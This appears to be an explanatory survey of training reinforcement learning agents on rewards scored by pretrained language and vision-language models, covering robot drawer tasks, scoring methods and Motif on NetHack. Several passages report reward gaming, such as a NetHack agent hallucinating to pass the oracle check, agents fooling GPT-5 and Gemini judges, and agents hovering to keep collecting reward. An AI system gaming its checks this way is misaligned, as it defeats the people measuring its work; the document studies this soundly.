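# Training reinforcement learning agents on learned rewards alone

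## What does it mean to train an agent on a learned reward alone?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In a board game, the rules of the game determine the reward. For most of what people would like a robot or a software agent to do, a person has to write a rule for assigning it. Over the past few years, researchers have tried using a large model, already trained on text or pictures, to score what the agent does. Researchers disagree about whether such scores can replace the written reward altogether or can only supplement it.

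### A robot arm and a drawer

In one task from *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm on a tabletop has to open a drawer. Once a second, the agent receives an observation made up of a picture from a camera on the arm's wrist, another from a camera looking over its shoulder, the position of the hand and the width of the gripper. It responds with an action, which moves the hand by up to 20 centimetres along each of three axes and, in some tasks, opens or closes the gripper. Each attempt, or episode, starts with the drawer fully closed and lasts twenty steps. It succeeds if the drawer comes out as far as a strip of tape about 10 centimetres inside it.

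The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In practice it is a neural network, and a beginner's network holds random numbers, so a beginner's arm flails. Training adjusts those numbers to raise the expected discounted return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t}\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, π is the policy, and E is the average over the episodes that policy can produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward worth more than late reward. Schroeder and colleagues set it to 0.9 on the real robot. A reward on the first step of an episode then counts in full, the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of its value, and on the last of the twenty steps for about 0.14. Opening the drawer quickly therefore yields a higher return than opening it slowly.

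The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the drawer reaches the tape and 0 at every other moment. Such a reward is called sparse because it is almost always zero. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) notes that a sparse reward is easy to define and matches the goal exactly, but gives the learning algorithm a gradient of zero nearly everywhere, and so no direction in which to improve. The algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts, so a hundred attempts that all received zero don't show which actions were better.

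To estimate the chance of a lucky success, suppose, with invented figures, that opening the drawer takes four suitable moves in a row and that a random arm has a one in ten chance of making each. One in ten thousand four-move sequences would then succeed. The real robot performs about 1,500 actions an hour, and Schroeder and colleagues stopped their own model's runs after two hours, or about 3,000 actions. A random arm would most likely end such a run without one success.

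*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models the difficulty mathematically by treating the policy's parameters as a point in a high-dimensional space, at distance D from a point where the policy reaches the goal. Without a gradient, training amounts to a random walk through that space. Each step of length 1 is as likely to lead back as forward, so the expected squared distance from the start grows by exactly 1 per step, and covering the distance D takes on the order of D² steps. If intermediate rewards divide the walk into k equal stretches, each stretch takes about (D/k)² steps, for a total of about D²/k. Four well-placed rewards, such as for reaching a handle, touching it, gripping it and pulling it, would cut the time to a quarter. The argument assumes that the intermediate rewards lie roughly on the direct route to the goal, and a real learning algorithm is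 more than a random walk, so the result is better read as a scaling law than as a forecast. It does explain why nearly everyone in this field wants denser rewards.

### Why people want to replace the written reward

The obvious way to get a denser reward is to write one by hand. Schroeder and colleagues use such a formula for drawers in simulation, where they need it to label training videos. It adds the hand's distance from the handle to the drawer's distance from its open position, with a weight between the two that a person tunes for each task. A smaller sum means more progress. The formula needs the exact positions of the handle and drawer, which a simulator provides but a camera does not. If the weight makes the hand's distance count for too much, an arm that merely stops beside the handle already earns most of the reward.

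Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, argue that hand-written rewards demand extensive domain knowledge and ad-hoc tuning, then fail to carry over to new robots and surroundings. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with researchers who had trained driving agents. For all eight publications whose authors described their process, the researchers had arrived at the reward by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its driving, then changed the weights and trained again. Of ten papers that the study examined closely, only one fully specified its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. A hand-written reward is often a formula that somebody adjusted until one algorithm behaved well, so it is not a gold standard for judging learned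 rewards.

Using a machine to write the reward function saves some labour, but some errors remain. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function as program code. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined such functions on 20 tasks for dexterous robot hands and found that 21.2% of Eureka's gave no useful learning signal, while a further 10.4% let the agent collect high reward while failing the task. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, but a failure rate close to them would still be a problem. Zheng and colleagues note that systems that generate reward code also need the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and that it is unclear how they would handle raw images or free text.

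The remaining option is to skip the formula and have a pretrained model judge the behaviour directly. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it picks up general knowledge in the process, such as that drawers have handles. A vision-language model is trained on images or video together with text, and can judge whether a picture fits a description such as "the drawer is open". A text-only language model needs a caption, a short text describing what has just happened. NetHack, a dungeon-exploration computer game often used in this research, supplies its own captions, printing a message such as "The door opens." on 10 to 20% of its screens. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge those messages.

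A learned reward is the number a model produces from such a judgement, whether by comparing, rating or measuring similarity. Besides saving labour, it can guide an agent before the agent earns any task reward. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open a locked door and comes across a key. The agent cannot learn that the key is useful until it happens to use one. A model trained on human writing can rate the key highly long before any task reward arrives.

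Exploration bonuses are an older remedy for sparse rewards. They reward the agent for reaching anything new or uncertain to it, so they require no knowledge of the task but can also encourage useless behaviour. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a robot at a desk that explores by hitting the desk at various speeds, because each speed is new. A person would have tried the drawer. Many papers call both learned rewards and exploration bonuses "intrinsic reward", although only learned rewards express a judgement about what is worth doing.

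### The strict meaning of "alone"

An agent trained on a learned reward alone sees no task reward, success labels or demonstrations during training. A task reward may well exist, but only the experimenter sees it, to evaluate the training.

Schroeder and colleagues meet this standard and also forbid tuning the scoring model to the task. Their robot arm starts with a random policy. They measure success as the share of test episodes in which the goal condition holds at any point, using ten episodes on the real robot or typically twenty in simulation. They never give these results to the agent or the scoring model. *RMTL* (2026) uses a similar setup in simulation. A frozen (no longer updated) vision-language model supplies the reward, and the policies learn from scratch without demonstrations.

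The definition restricts what the agent learns from, but not how the scoring model is trained. Schroeder and colleagues trained their scoring model on more than 40,000 videos, built from expert demonstrations and deliberately spoiled versions of them. The tasks for which they prepared such data included opening and closing drawers, so the model was already familiar with drawers, though not with the one in their laboratory. "Alone" therefore means that the agent learns the new task without human help, even if the scoring model was trained with it earlier.

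Most studies relax the definition in some way. Huang and colleagues keep a sparse task reward of 1 and add the model's scores to it. They also supply a walkthrough in which experts break the task into steps, and adapt the scoring model with expert trajectories. *Large Reward Models* (2026) starts from a policy that has already learned by imitation. Such a policy may come close to success from the start and so avoid the hardest part of the drawer problem.

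Help from the task reward is easier to overlook when it comes through the data used to train the learned reward. Klissarov and colleagues trained their reward on a large collection of game messages, recorded from agents that were learning, over a billion steps, to maximise NetHack's own score. They removed the actions and rewards, but the messages still came from places that score-trained players had reached. Zheng and colleagues object that collecting varied data often requires a workable reward, which is what was missing to begin with. Their own system takes its captions from the learning agent's play. Sancaktar and colleagues also avoid the task reward, by collecting their starting data with an exploration bonus.

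Prompts can also include hints about how to do the task. The default prompt in *Motif* tells the language model to prefer players who maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Klissarov and colleagues compare it with a version that contains no such hints. An experimenter with a particular task in mind has to give some instruction, because otherwise nothing specifies that a robot arm should open the drawer and leave the lamp alone. The strict definition therefore has to allow prompts that name the goal, but it can fairly exclude those that describe how good players reach it.

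The task reward can influence even a careful experiment through the experimenter's choices. Schroeder and colleagues used the general-purpose models GPT-5 and Gemini as scorers to compare with their own model. They tried several prompts on ten simple simulated tasks and kept the format that produced the highest number of true successes. The agents never saw those successes, but the choice of prompt format depended on them. This choice favoured GPT-5 and Gemini, so it didn't make Schroeder and colleagues' own model look better by comparison.

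An agent can train without a task reward and still learn from more than a learned reward. Adeniji and colleagues use no task reward in the first phase of training, but they add an exploration bonus to the learned reward and give the bonus nine tenths of the weight. *Motif* is a borderline case. Its reward shrinks each time a message repeats within an episode, so the agent is partly rewarded for variety.

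### What counts as useful behaviour

The simplest measure is success on the hidden task reward, such as whether the drawer reached the tape. It suits agents with a single goal. For open-ended environments, researchers more often measure progress or contact with objects. Zheng and colleagues record how far a NetHack agent trained only on the learned reward has advanced in experience and depth, how much gold it holds and how many distinct places it has visited. Sancaktar and colleagues count how often a simulated arm handles the things on a desk, including a drawer. A third measure is whether the early training makes later learning faster, so an arm that has never opened a drawer can still have learned something valuable. Adeniji and colleagues take a policy trained without task rewards, switch on a scripted task reward, and compare its progress with that of an agent starting from scratch.

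The measures can disagree. In one small game that Sancaktar and colleagues use, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach an exit. An agent with the learned reward and no exploration bonus often picks up the key, which looks like progress, but then seldom finds the door. Conversely, on the simulated desk, an agent driven only by an exploration bonus mostly stretches its arm and occasionally pushes a sliding cabinet shut, which counts as solving a task even though the behaviour is hardly useful.

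The hidden task reward is also a program that a person wrote, so it can be wrong, and a success rate is more informative when someone has also watched the agent. One NetHack task asks the agent to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the learned reward and the task reward together, and it succeeded in about 30% of attempts while almost never leaving the first level. It had learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse and wait until a passing monster looked like the oracle, which satisfied the game's check.

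### Two conditions for success

For training on a learned reward alone to work, the reward must score the agent's behaviour accurately, and maximising it must lead the agent to make progress on the task. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, if a robot arm is learning to open a drawer and its gripper blocks the camera's view, the reward model may wrongly score the drawer as open. The arm then receives a false positive reward, and training will steer it back to that pose.

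Schroeder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure by plotting the success that the scoring model perceives against actual success. When perceived success is high and actual success is low, the agent has found a way to score well without succeeding. Most failures under GPT-5 and Gemini were of this kind. When both are low, the scores were too flat or too noisy to learn from, which was the more common failure under their own model. *RMTL* likewise reports a nearly flat reward when a single prompt describes only the final goal. Low scores are ambiguous, because the model may have missed real progress, such as a latch that released too briefly to see, or it may be right that nothing has happened yet, in which case the agent has no signal about what to try next.

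An agent can also earn high, accurate scores without completing the task. In another of the games in *SENSEI*, the agent has to open a chest with a key. When trained on the learned reward alone, it often carries the key to the chest and then hovers there. The model is right to rate that situation highly, but opening the chest ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting reward. A robot arm holding a drawer handle may have a similar incentive not to pull if it earns a fair score every second and a clumsy pull could make it lose its grip.

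## How does a pretrained model score what an agent does?

To reward a robot arm for opening a drawer, a scoring system has to turn a camera picture and a sentence such as "the drawer is open" into a number. Researchers can get that number from a pretrained model in several ways. They can use the model to measure how well the picture matches the sentence, or prompt it to choose the better of two pictures, judge a single picture, or estimate how far the task has advanced. These methods differ widely in how much computation they need, and they can give very different rewards for the same behaviour.

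### Similarity between a picture and an instruction

The cheapest method usually relies on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a vision-language model with two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on images with captions pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings as the reward:

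$$R(o)=\frac{I(o)\cdot T(l)}{\lVert I(o)\rVert\,\lVert T(l)\rVert}$$

Here o is the image, l is the instruction, and I and T are the image and text encoders. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, using invented two-number embeddings, if the instruction's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), an image at (0.8, 0.6) gets a reward of 0.96 and an image at (1, 0) gets 0.6.

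The program stores images as the agent acts. At intervals, the image encoder embeds a batch of them, and the program computes the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and the instruction's. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent with these similarities as rewards. The program needs to embed the instruction only once. Nobody has to supply labels, demonstrations or the simulator's internal variables.

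An image embedding describes the whole scene, including the table and the lighting, when only the drawer matters. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore add a baseline text for the neutral state, such as "a humanoid robot" where the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let **s**, **g** and **b** be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward becomes

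$$R(o)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2$$

where proj_L **s** is the point on the line closest to **s**. With α at 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine. With α at 1, only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and everything else in the picture drops out. Since the line may also miss something relevant, Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune, and most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

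They tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Training failed with the simulator's plain graphics, but after they added realistic textures, agents succeeded every time at most values of α. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate as judged by one of the researchers. It never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

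Another variant compares changes. The formula comes from image editing, where *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) gives it as one way to check that an edit has altered a picture as requested. Applied to an agent, with o₀ as the starting image and b as a text describing the start, it reads

$$R(o_t)=\cos\big(I(o_t)-I(o_0),\;T(l)-T(b)\big)$$

For the drawer, b could be "a closed drawer" and l "an open drawer". Whatever stays the same between the two pictures cancels out. But a cosine measures only direction, so a drawer that has moved a centimetre could score as high as one that is fully open. On the first step nothing has changed, so the formula gives no value.

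The raw cosine similarity also has no natural threshold for success. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) addresses this by comparing the instruction with other possible goals in the same environment. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability of the intended goal exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. This reward detects success, but it has all the drawbacks of a sparse reward.

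### Choosing the better of two observations

A generative vision-language model, which can answer questions in words, allows a different approach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, draw pairs of images from the agent's recent experience and ask the model which one better fits the goal. The answers serve as training data for a small neural network, the reward model, which gives every single image a score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons:

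$$P(o_1\succ o_2)=\frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)}+e^{r(o_2)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers the first observation. Suppose the network scores a half-open drawer at 1.2 and a closed one at 0.2. Since e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^0.2 about 1.22, the formula gives 3.32 / 4.54, or about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(\text{preferred}\succ\text{rejected})$$

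over all labelled pairs. If the judge did choose the half-open drawer, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If it chose the closed one, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pulls the two scores together until, after enough such labels, their order flips.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same choices equally well. The zero point is arbitrary, and designers have to fix the scale some other way before an agent can use it. Comparisons tolerate random mistakes. If the judge picks the better of two similar pictures 84% of the time, the best-fitting difference in score is log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66, so the better picture still gets the higher score. But if the judge makes consistent mistakes, the network learns them just as it learns correct answers.

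Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024, on 100 pairs of pictures from a drawer-opening task. Its accuracy ranged from 70% to 91% across ten tasks. Two smaller open models scored 50% on the drawer task, no better than chance.

A judge may also find no difference. Some systems discard such pairs. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) counts them as half a vote each way, which draws the two scores together. Ties are common. When *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) compared judgements of single images with judgements of short videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about images in 41.6% of cases, wrong in 15.6%, and expressed no preference in 42.8%. For videos, it was right in 51.5% and wrong in 15.0%.

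Videos show movement, such as whether a hammer struck with its head or its handle, but they make the fitting harder because the Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the sum of the scores over a whole clip, and a single preference doesn't show which frames led to it. Ni and colleagues also ask the model how important each frame is, and use the answers as a loose guide when training the network. The rank correlation between the learned reward and actual progress along expert demonstrations rose from 0.56 to 0.77.

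### Direct labels and ratings

A simpler method is to have the model label one piece of behaviour, for example as "success" or "failure". Zheng and colleagues do this in NetHack, where a language model labels a caption by whether it describes something helpful. Other prompts have the model give a number from 0 to 5, or a rating such as "bad", "average" or "good".

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that ratings use a model's time better than comparisons do. For a comparison, the model must process two clips, and the result is only their order. Early in training, most pairs consist of two failures, so the model either reports a difference that isn't there or gives no preference, whereas a rating of "bad" for each clip is still usable.

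When nearly every early clip is bad, a network trained on the ratings can learn to predict "bad" for everything. Luu and colleagues counter this by including every rating level in each training batch and using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Four levels worked worse than two or three on both tasks they tested, probably because the pretrained model applied the extra levels inconsistently. Two levels were best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or out, and three were best for a drawer, which can be partly open.

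Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of direct labels in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, with a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent had done, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. A short program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers used separately written reward functions, which defined what each user wanted, only for evaluation.

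The first experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the agent accepts or rejects. The objectives were preferences such as rejecting any offer below 30%. The prompt did not state the rule and gave only examples, either ten labelled offers or a single offer with an explanation. The second experiment used matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose an action and a table determines what both receive. The prompt named a known concept, such as the greatest total welfare, without examples. In the third experiment, an agent called Alice bargained with a fixed partner over books, hats and balls. Alice's objective was to bargain in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile", which the prompt conveyed through three examples with explanations.

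| Task | Correct labels from GPT-3 | Agent's accuracy, GPT-3 reward | Agent's accuracy, baseline | Agent's accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

In the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation, the baseline was a small model trained on the same few examples. In the matrix games, it was GPT-3 without a stated objective. Kwon and colleagues also had ten people choose a negotiating style and supply examples of it. On a five-point scale, these users rated agents trained for their style at 3.72 on average, and agents trained for the opposite style at 1.56.

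The matrix games show that an agent can succeed more often than its labels are correct. Labels that were right 61% of the time still produced agents that were right 88% of the time, because several outcomes may satisfy an objective and the agent needs to find only one of them. The opposite happened in the negotiation. For the versatile style, the small baseline model labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, but it answered "no" 96% of the time, so the agent had almost no approved behaviour to imitate.

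None of these tasks demanded much exploration. The Ultimatum Game lasts one step and offers two actions, and each matrix game has four possible outcomes, so an agent choosing at random soon tries them all. A negotiation can run to 100 steps, but the styles are common enough to turn up by chance. Even for "versatile", about three in ten negotiations during training qualified. A robot arm moving at random would open a drawer far less often. The task reward also played a small part, since the example negotiations in the prompts came from an agent trained on the game's original reward. Kwon and colleagues showed that a language model can recognise the behaviour a user wants from very little description, in settings where the agent was bound to produce some of that behaviour anyway.

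### Estimating progress

For longer tasks, a success label arrives too late to guide the agent, so many recent systems estimate how far the task has advanced. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, progress is harder to judge than success because a single image may not show it. A robot putting away several identical cups looks much the same while picking up the first and the second, so a model that sees only the current image may rate both moments equally.

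An early way to supply context was to include the starting image. Adeniji and colleagues use a score from R3M, a model trained on first-person videos of people's daily activities. R3M takes the first image, the current image and an instruction, and estimates how well the instruction explains what happened between the two images. It was trained to give higher scores as a video went on and to score the correct instruction higher than a wrong one.

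Newer systems, such as Schroeder and colleagues' SOLE-R1, fine-tune large vision-language models to answer questions about progress. The training labels often come from the timing of frames in a successful demonstration, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. As Zhang and colleagues note, such labels take almost no work to produce. But careful alignment can take many seconds without visible progress, and a real agent drops things and starts again. A model trained only on smooth successes may therefore learn to measure elapsed time instead of progress.

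A system can also reward recent improvement instead of giving each image an overall score. Chen and colleagues train a second network on the same preference labels to compare the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. The reward is +1 for an improvement, −1 for a setback and 0 when the network gives inconsistent answers for the two possible orders of the images. Such a reward can express goals that a single score cannot. In one of their test environments, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No single score can reward this at every step, because each position would need a higher score than the one before it, all the way round and back to the start. Agents trained on the comparison learned the task, while agents trained on a single score failed. Subtracting the earlier image's score from the current one's worked less well than training the comparison directly, because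 the errors in both scores end up in the difference.

### Why a small network usually does the scoring

Querying a large model at every step is rarely practical. If each query took one second, a million steps would take more than eleven days and a billion steps almost 32 years. Most systems therefore query the large model on a sample of behaviour and train a small network to reproduce its judgements, which is called distillation. *Motif* does this with preferences between NetHack messages. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, a typical preference-based method needed about 5,000 labels for each of seven simulated robot tasks, and its queries cost $0.79 per training run on average. Schroeder and colleagues can run a large model throughout training partly because a real robot acts slowly.

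Distillation can also improve the reward. When Chen and colleagues replaced their small comparison network with direct queries to the large model at every step, the agents did worse. The large model's individual answers vary, and a network trained on thousands of them averages out some of that noise.

The drawback is that the network is trained only on the behaviour in its sample. As the agent improves, it will reach situations outside that sample, where the network's scores are unreliable. One remedy is to keep querying the large model during training. Luu and colleagues do so at regular intervals, retrain the network, and then recompute the reward for all the agent's stored experience. But with retraining, the same behaviour may earn a different reward a few hours later. Chen and colleagues scored one expert demonstration at two points in training and found that the single-image scores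 had shifted considerably, while the comparisons had stayed more stable.

### Acting compared with judging

A 2025 study by Klissarov, who also led *Motif*, and colleagues compared using a language model to act with using one to judge a learning agent. It covered four domains: five difficult web tasks (such as ticking the right boxes), the word-guessing game Wordle, NetHack, and three tasks for a simulated robot arm that sees through a camera. The model that acted was GPT-4o, which was given worked examples and rounds of self-criticism. It is proprietary and stronger than the open models used as judges, which were Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images. The agents that learned from these judgments saw no task reward, and each result is an average over ten runs.

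GPT-4o did about as well as the reward-trained agents only on the web tasks, where the actions are close to ordinary language. To find out why, Klissarov and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell a real next observation from a random one, and a real action from a random one. It did relatively poorly at both. A model can apparently correctly rate an open drawer as better than a closed one without being able to identify which motor command will open it.

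They also compared four ways to obtain the reward: preferences, a direct score from 0 to 5, embedding similarity, and reward code. With reward code, as in Eureka, the model writes a program that computes the reward instead of judging the behaviour itself. The program needs the environment's variables, or a substitute that extracts them from the image.

Preferences were the only method that worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well as preferences on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack, and similarity did worst overall. Code was competitive on the robot tasks only with help. When GPT-4o wrote reward code from images, the success rate was 0% without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% with one, while preferences from the much smaller PaliGemma reached 72%. Averaged over the domains, agents trained on preferences scored 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents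 trained on human-designed rewards. That average slightly overstates how well preferences did, because for the robot tasks it uses a version of PaliGemma with extra training.

The preference reward helps partly because the agent receives it early. In a small grid game with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned score jumped when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, whereas the task reward came only at the end. The agent learned in a fraction of the time. More generally, the scores resembled a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can still expect from a situation. In Wordle, they correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player. This makes sense because the pretrained model is prompted to choose the observation that shows the most progress, which is usually the one from which the agent can expect the most reward.

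Preferences were unreliable when the model could not interpret the scene or had not been given the rules. An agent trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded at sweeping a puck into a hole only 15% of the time. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on about a hundred pictures from the task, captioned by GPT-4o, raised the success rate substantially. In a version of Wordle with altered colour codes, Llama 3's preferences lost most of their relation to good play until the prompt explained the new rules.

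They also failed when the judge had too little information or its labels were out of date. *Motif* reduces the reward for repeated messages. Klissarov and colleagues tried to achieve the same effect in NetHack using only a prompt that asked the model to disfavour repetitive play. This worked when the model compared sequences of observations and kept labelling new behaviour as the agent learned. Performance collapsed with single observations or with labels collected once in advance.

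### How far the comparisons agree

Ni and colleagues compared the main methods on seven simulated robot tasks, including opening a drawer, hammering a nail and inserting a peg. The table's success rates are averages over those seven tasks, and its costs are averages over ten tasks that also include cloth, rope and water.

| Source of the reward | Success rate | Cost of queries per run | Hours per run |
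|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.8% | none | 2.6 |
| Ratings | 37.0% | $0.55 | 5.8 |
| Preferences between images | 56.8% | $0.79 | 6.7 |
| Reward code (Eureka) | 75.5% | $0.03 | 1.9 |
| Code and video preferences combined (*CoRe*) | 99.0% | $0.37 | 2.2 |
| Human-designed dense reward | 99.3% | none | 1.0 |

Reward code outperforms preferences here, partly because the simulator provides the exact positions of the nail and the peg. Eureka also chooses among candidate programs by how well the resulting agents complete the task, so it uses the task reward, which the strict definition of "alone" rules out. *CoRe* avoids this by keeping the program that agrees best with the video preferences, though it still needs a description of the simulator's variables.

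Preferences beat ratings in this table, but Luu and colleagues found the reverse. With equal numbers of queries, their ratings matched preferences on the drawer task and did much better on a set of household tasks, where the preference method barely learned. The number of queries may explain part of the disagreement. Each of the 20 household instructions received only 75 labels, very few if each label gives only the order of two clips, while Ni and colleagues gave both methods around 5,000 labels per robot task. Each group also developed one of the competing methods and had more reason to tune its own than the other's.

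Even the same method can give very different results in different experiments. For sweeping the puck into the hole, preferences between images led to 100% success in Chen and colleagues' experiments, 58% in Ni and colleagues' and 15% with the unmodified PaliGemma. For plain CLIP similarity, Chen and colleagues report 67% and Ni and colleagues 0%. Chen and colleagues reported the highest success rate reached during each training run, tested with five episodes, while Ni and colleagues reported the final success rate, which is lower if an agent learns a task and then forgets it.

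The most common ranking puts similarity last. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern in Minecraft, an open-world game about gathering resources and building. Their agents milked a cow in 37% of attempts with CLIP similarity, 50% with preferences turned into a single score, and 95% when the comparison with earlier images was added. The choice of pretrained model can matter as much as the choice of method. When Klissarov and colleagues replaced PaliGemma with a vision version of Llama 3.2 and kept the same preference method, results on the robot tasks improved significantly.

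## Have agents learned a complex game from a language model's scores alone?

NetHack, the dungeon game whose messages *Motif* used, is a much harder test than opening a drawer or sweeping a puck into a hole. Those tasks each involve one goal and a few objects, while a NetHack agent needs many different skills just to stay alive.

### The game and its score

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player descends through about fifty dungeon levels, takes an amulet from the bottom and carries it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot memorise a route, and a player whose character dies has to start over. The game is also difficult, according to Zheng and colleagues, because the player sees only part of the surroundings, chance affects many outcomes, and winning takes tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

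The NetHack Learning Environment, the software that connects learning agents to the game, defines several tasks. In the score task, the reward is the points the game gives for fairly frequent events, such as killing a monster, collecting gold or reaching a new level. The staircase tasks give a reward of 50 when the agent reaches the second, third or fourth level, and nothing otherwise. The oracle task gives 50 when the agent stands next to the oracle, who is somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels.

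NetHack's in-game score is only a rough guide to good play. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), a report on a competition between programs that play the game, puts the lowest possible score for a win at 12,200 and the average winning score at 6.98 million. Some experts try to win with as few points as they can.

### From messages to a reward

To collect messages, Klissarov and colleagues first trained ten agents on the game score and recorded 100 games from each after every 100 million steps. This gave them about ten million observations from players of varying strength. They drew 500,000 pairs from this collection and gave the two messages in each pair to Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta. They prompted the model to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and then pick the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither.

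The model's reasoning was not always sound. In one published example, it preferred a message about "a staircase up" and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone," partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. A staircase up leads to a shallower level, although finding one is still more informative than bumping into rock.

Klissarov and colleagues then fitted a small network to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model. The network takes only the message as input, not the map or the character's health. It gave some of its highest scores to "The door opens.", "You descend the stairs." and "You kill the newt!", and some of its lowest to messages about kicking a kitten or collapsing under a heavy load. It also tended to score long messages higher without good reason.

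The agent does not receive these scores directly. Let s(m) be the network's score for message m, rescaled so that scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is

$$r(m)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{s(m)}{N(m)^{3}} & \text{if } s(m)\ge\epsilon\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is the median score. The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, where Klissarov and colleagues expected the labels to contribute mostly noise. Some real information disappears with it, since kicking the kitten now costs the agent nothing.

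Dividing by N(m)³ makes repeating a message almost worthless. The first "The door opens." in a game earns its full reward, the second an eighth and the third a twenty-seventh. Because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … adds up to about 1.2, an agent that opened doors forever would earn only about 20% more than one that opened a single door. But the count applies to the exact wording, so killing a gecko after a newt earns a full reward again.

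### Playing without the score

Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score itself. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which an agent without a task reward had beaten one trained on a fairly dense task reward in a complex game. Adding the game score to the learned reward improved results further, but giving the score too much weight made them worse, eventually reducing them to the level of training on the score alone.

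Klissarov and colleagues published the scores as learning curves and a data file, without stating averages in the text. Their experiments with the message collection give a rough idea of how high the scores were. When they discarded every pair with a message from a game above 700 points, about a fifth of the pairs remained, which implies that a little under half the messages came from games below 700. The best *Motif* agents performed roughly twice as well as the agents that had supplied the messages. The *Motif* agents were still far from the 12,200 points needed for a win, so all these results concern the opening of the game.

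An agent trained on the score can end up with a lower score because it learns a short-sighted strategy. It goes down the stairs as fast as possible, collecting gold and the points for each new level, and soon meets monsters that kill it. The agent trained only on the learned reward survived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The combined agent didn't survive as long, but it went deeper with better fighting skills and collected more gold.

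The two rewards also led agents to treat the player's pet differently. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points itself. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the learned reward, though the latter figure varied widely between runs. Few people would kill the pet for points, so agents trained on the learned reward played more like people in this respect.

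In the staircase tasks, the agent with the learned reward often reached the third and fourth levels without any reward for doing so, while agents trained on the task reward alone never reached them. It helped that the game continued after the agent reached the required level in runs without the task reward. If the game had ended there, the agent would have had a reason to stay away from that level, like the agent in *SENSEI* that hovered beside the chest.

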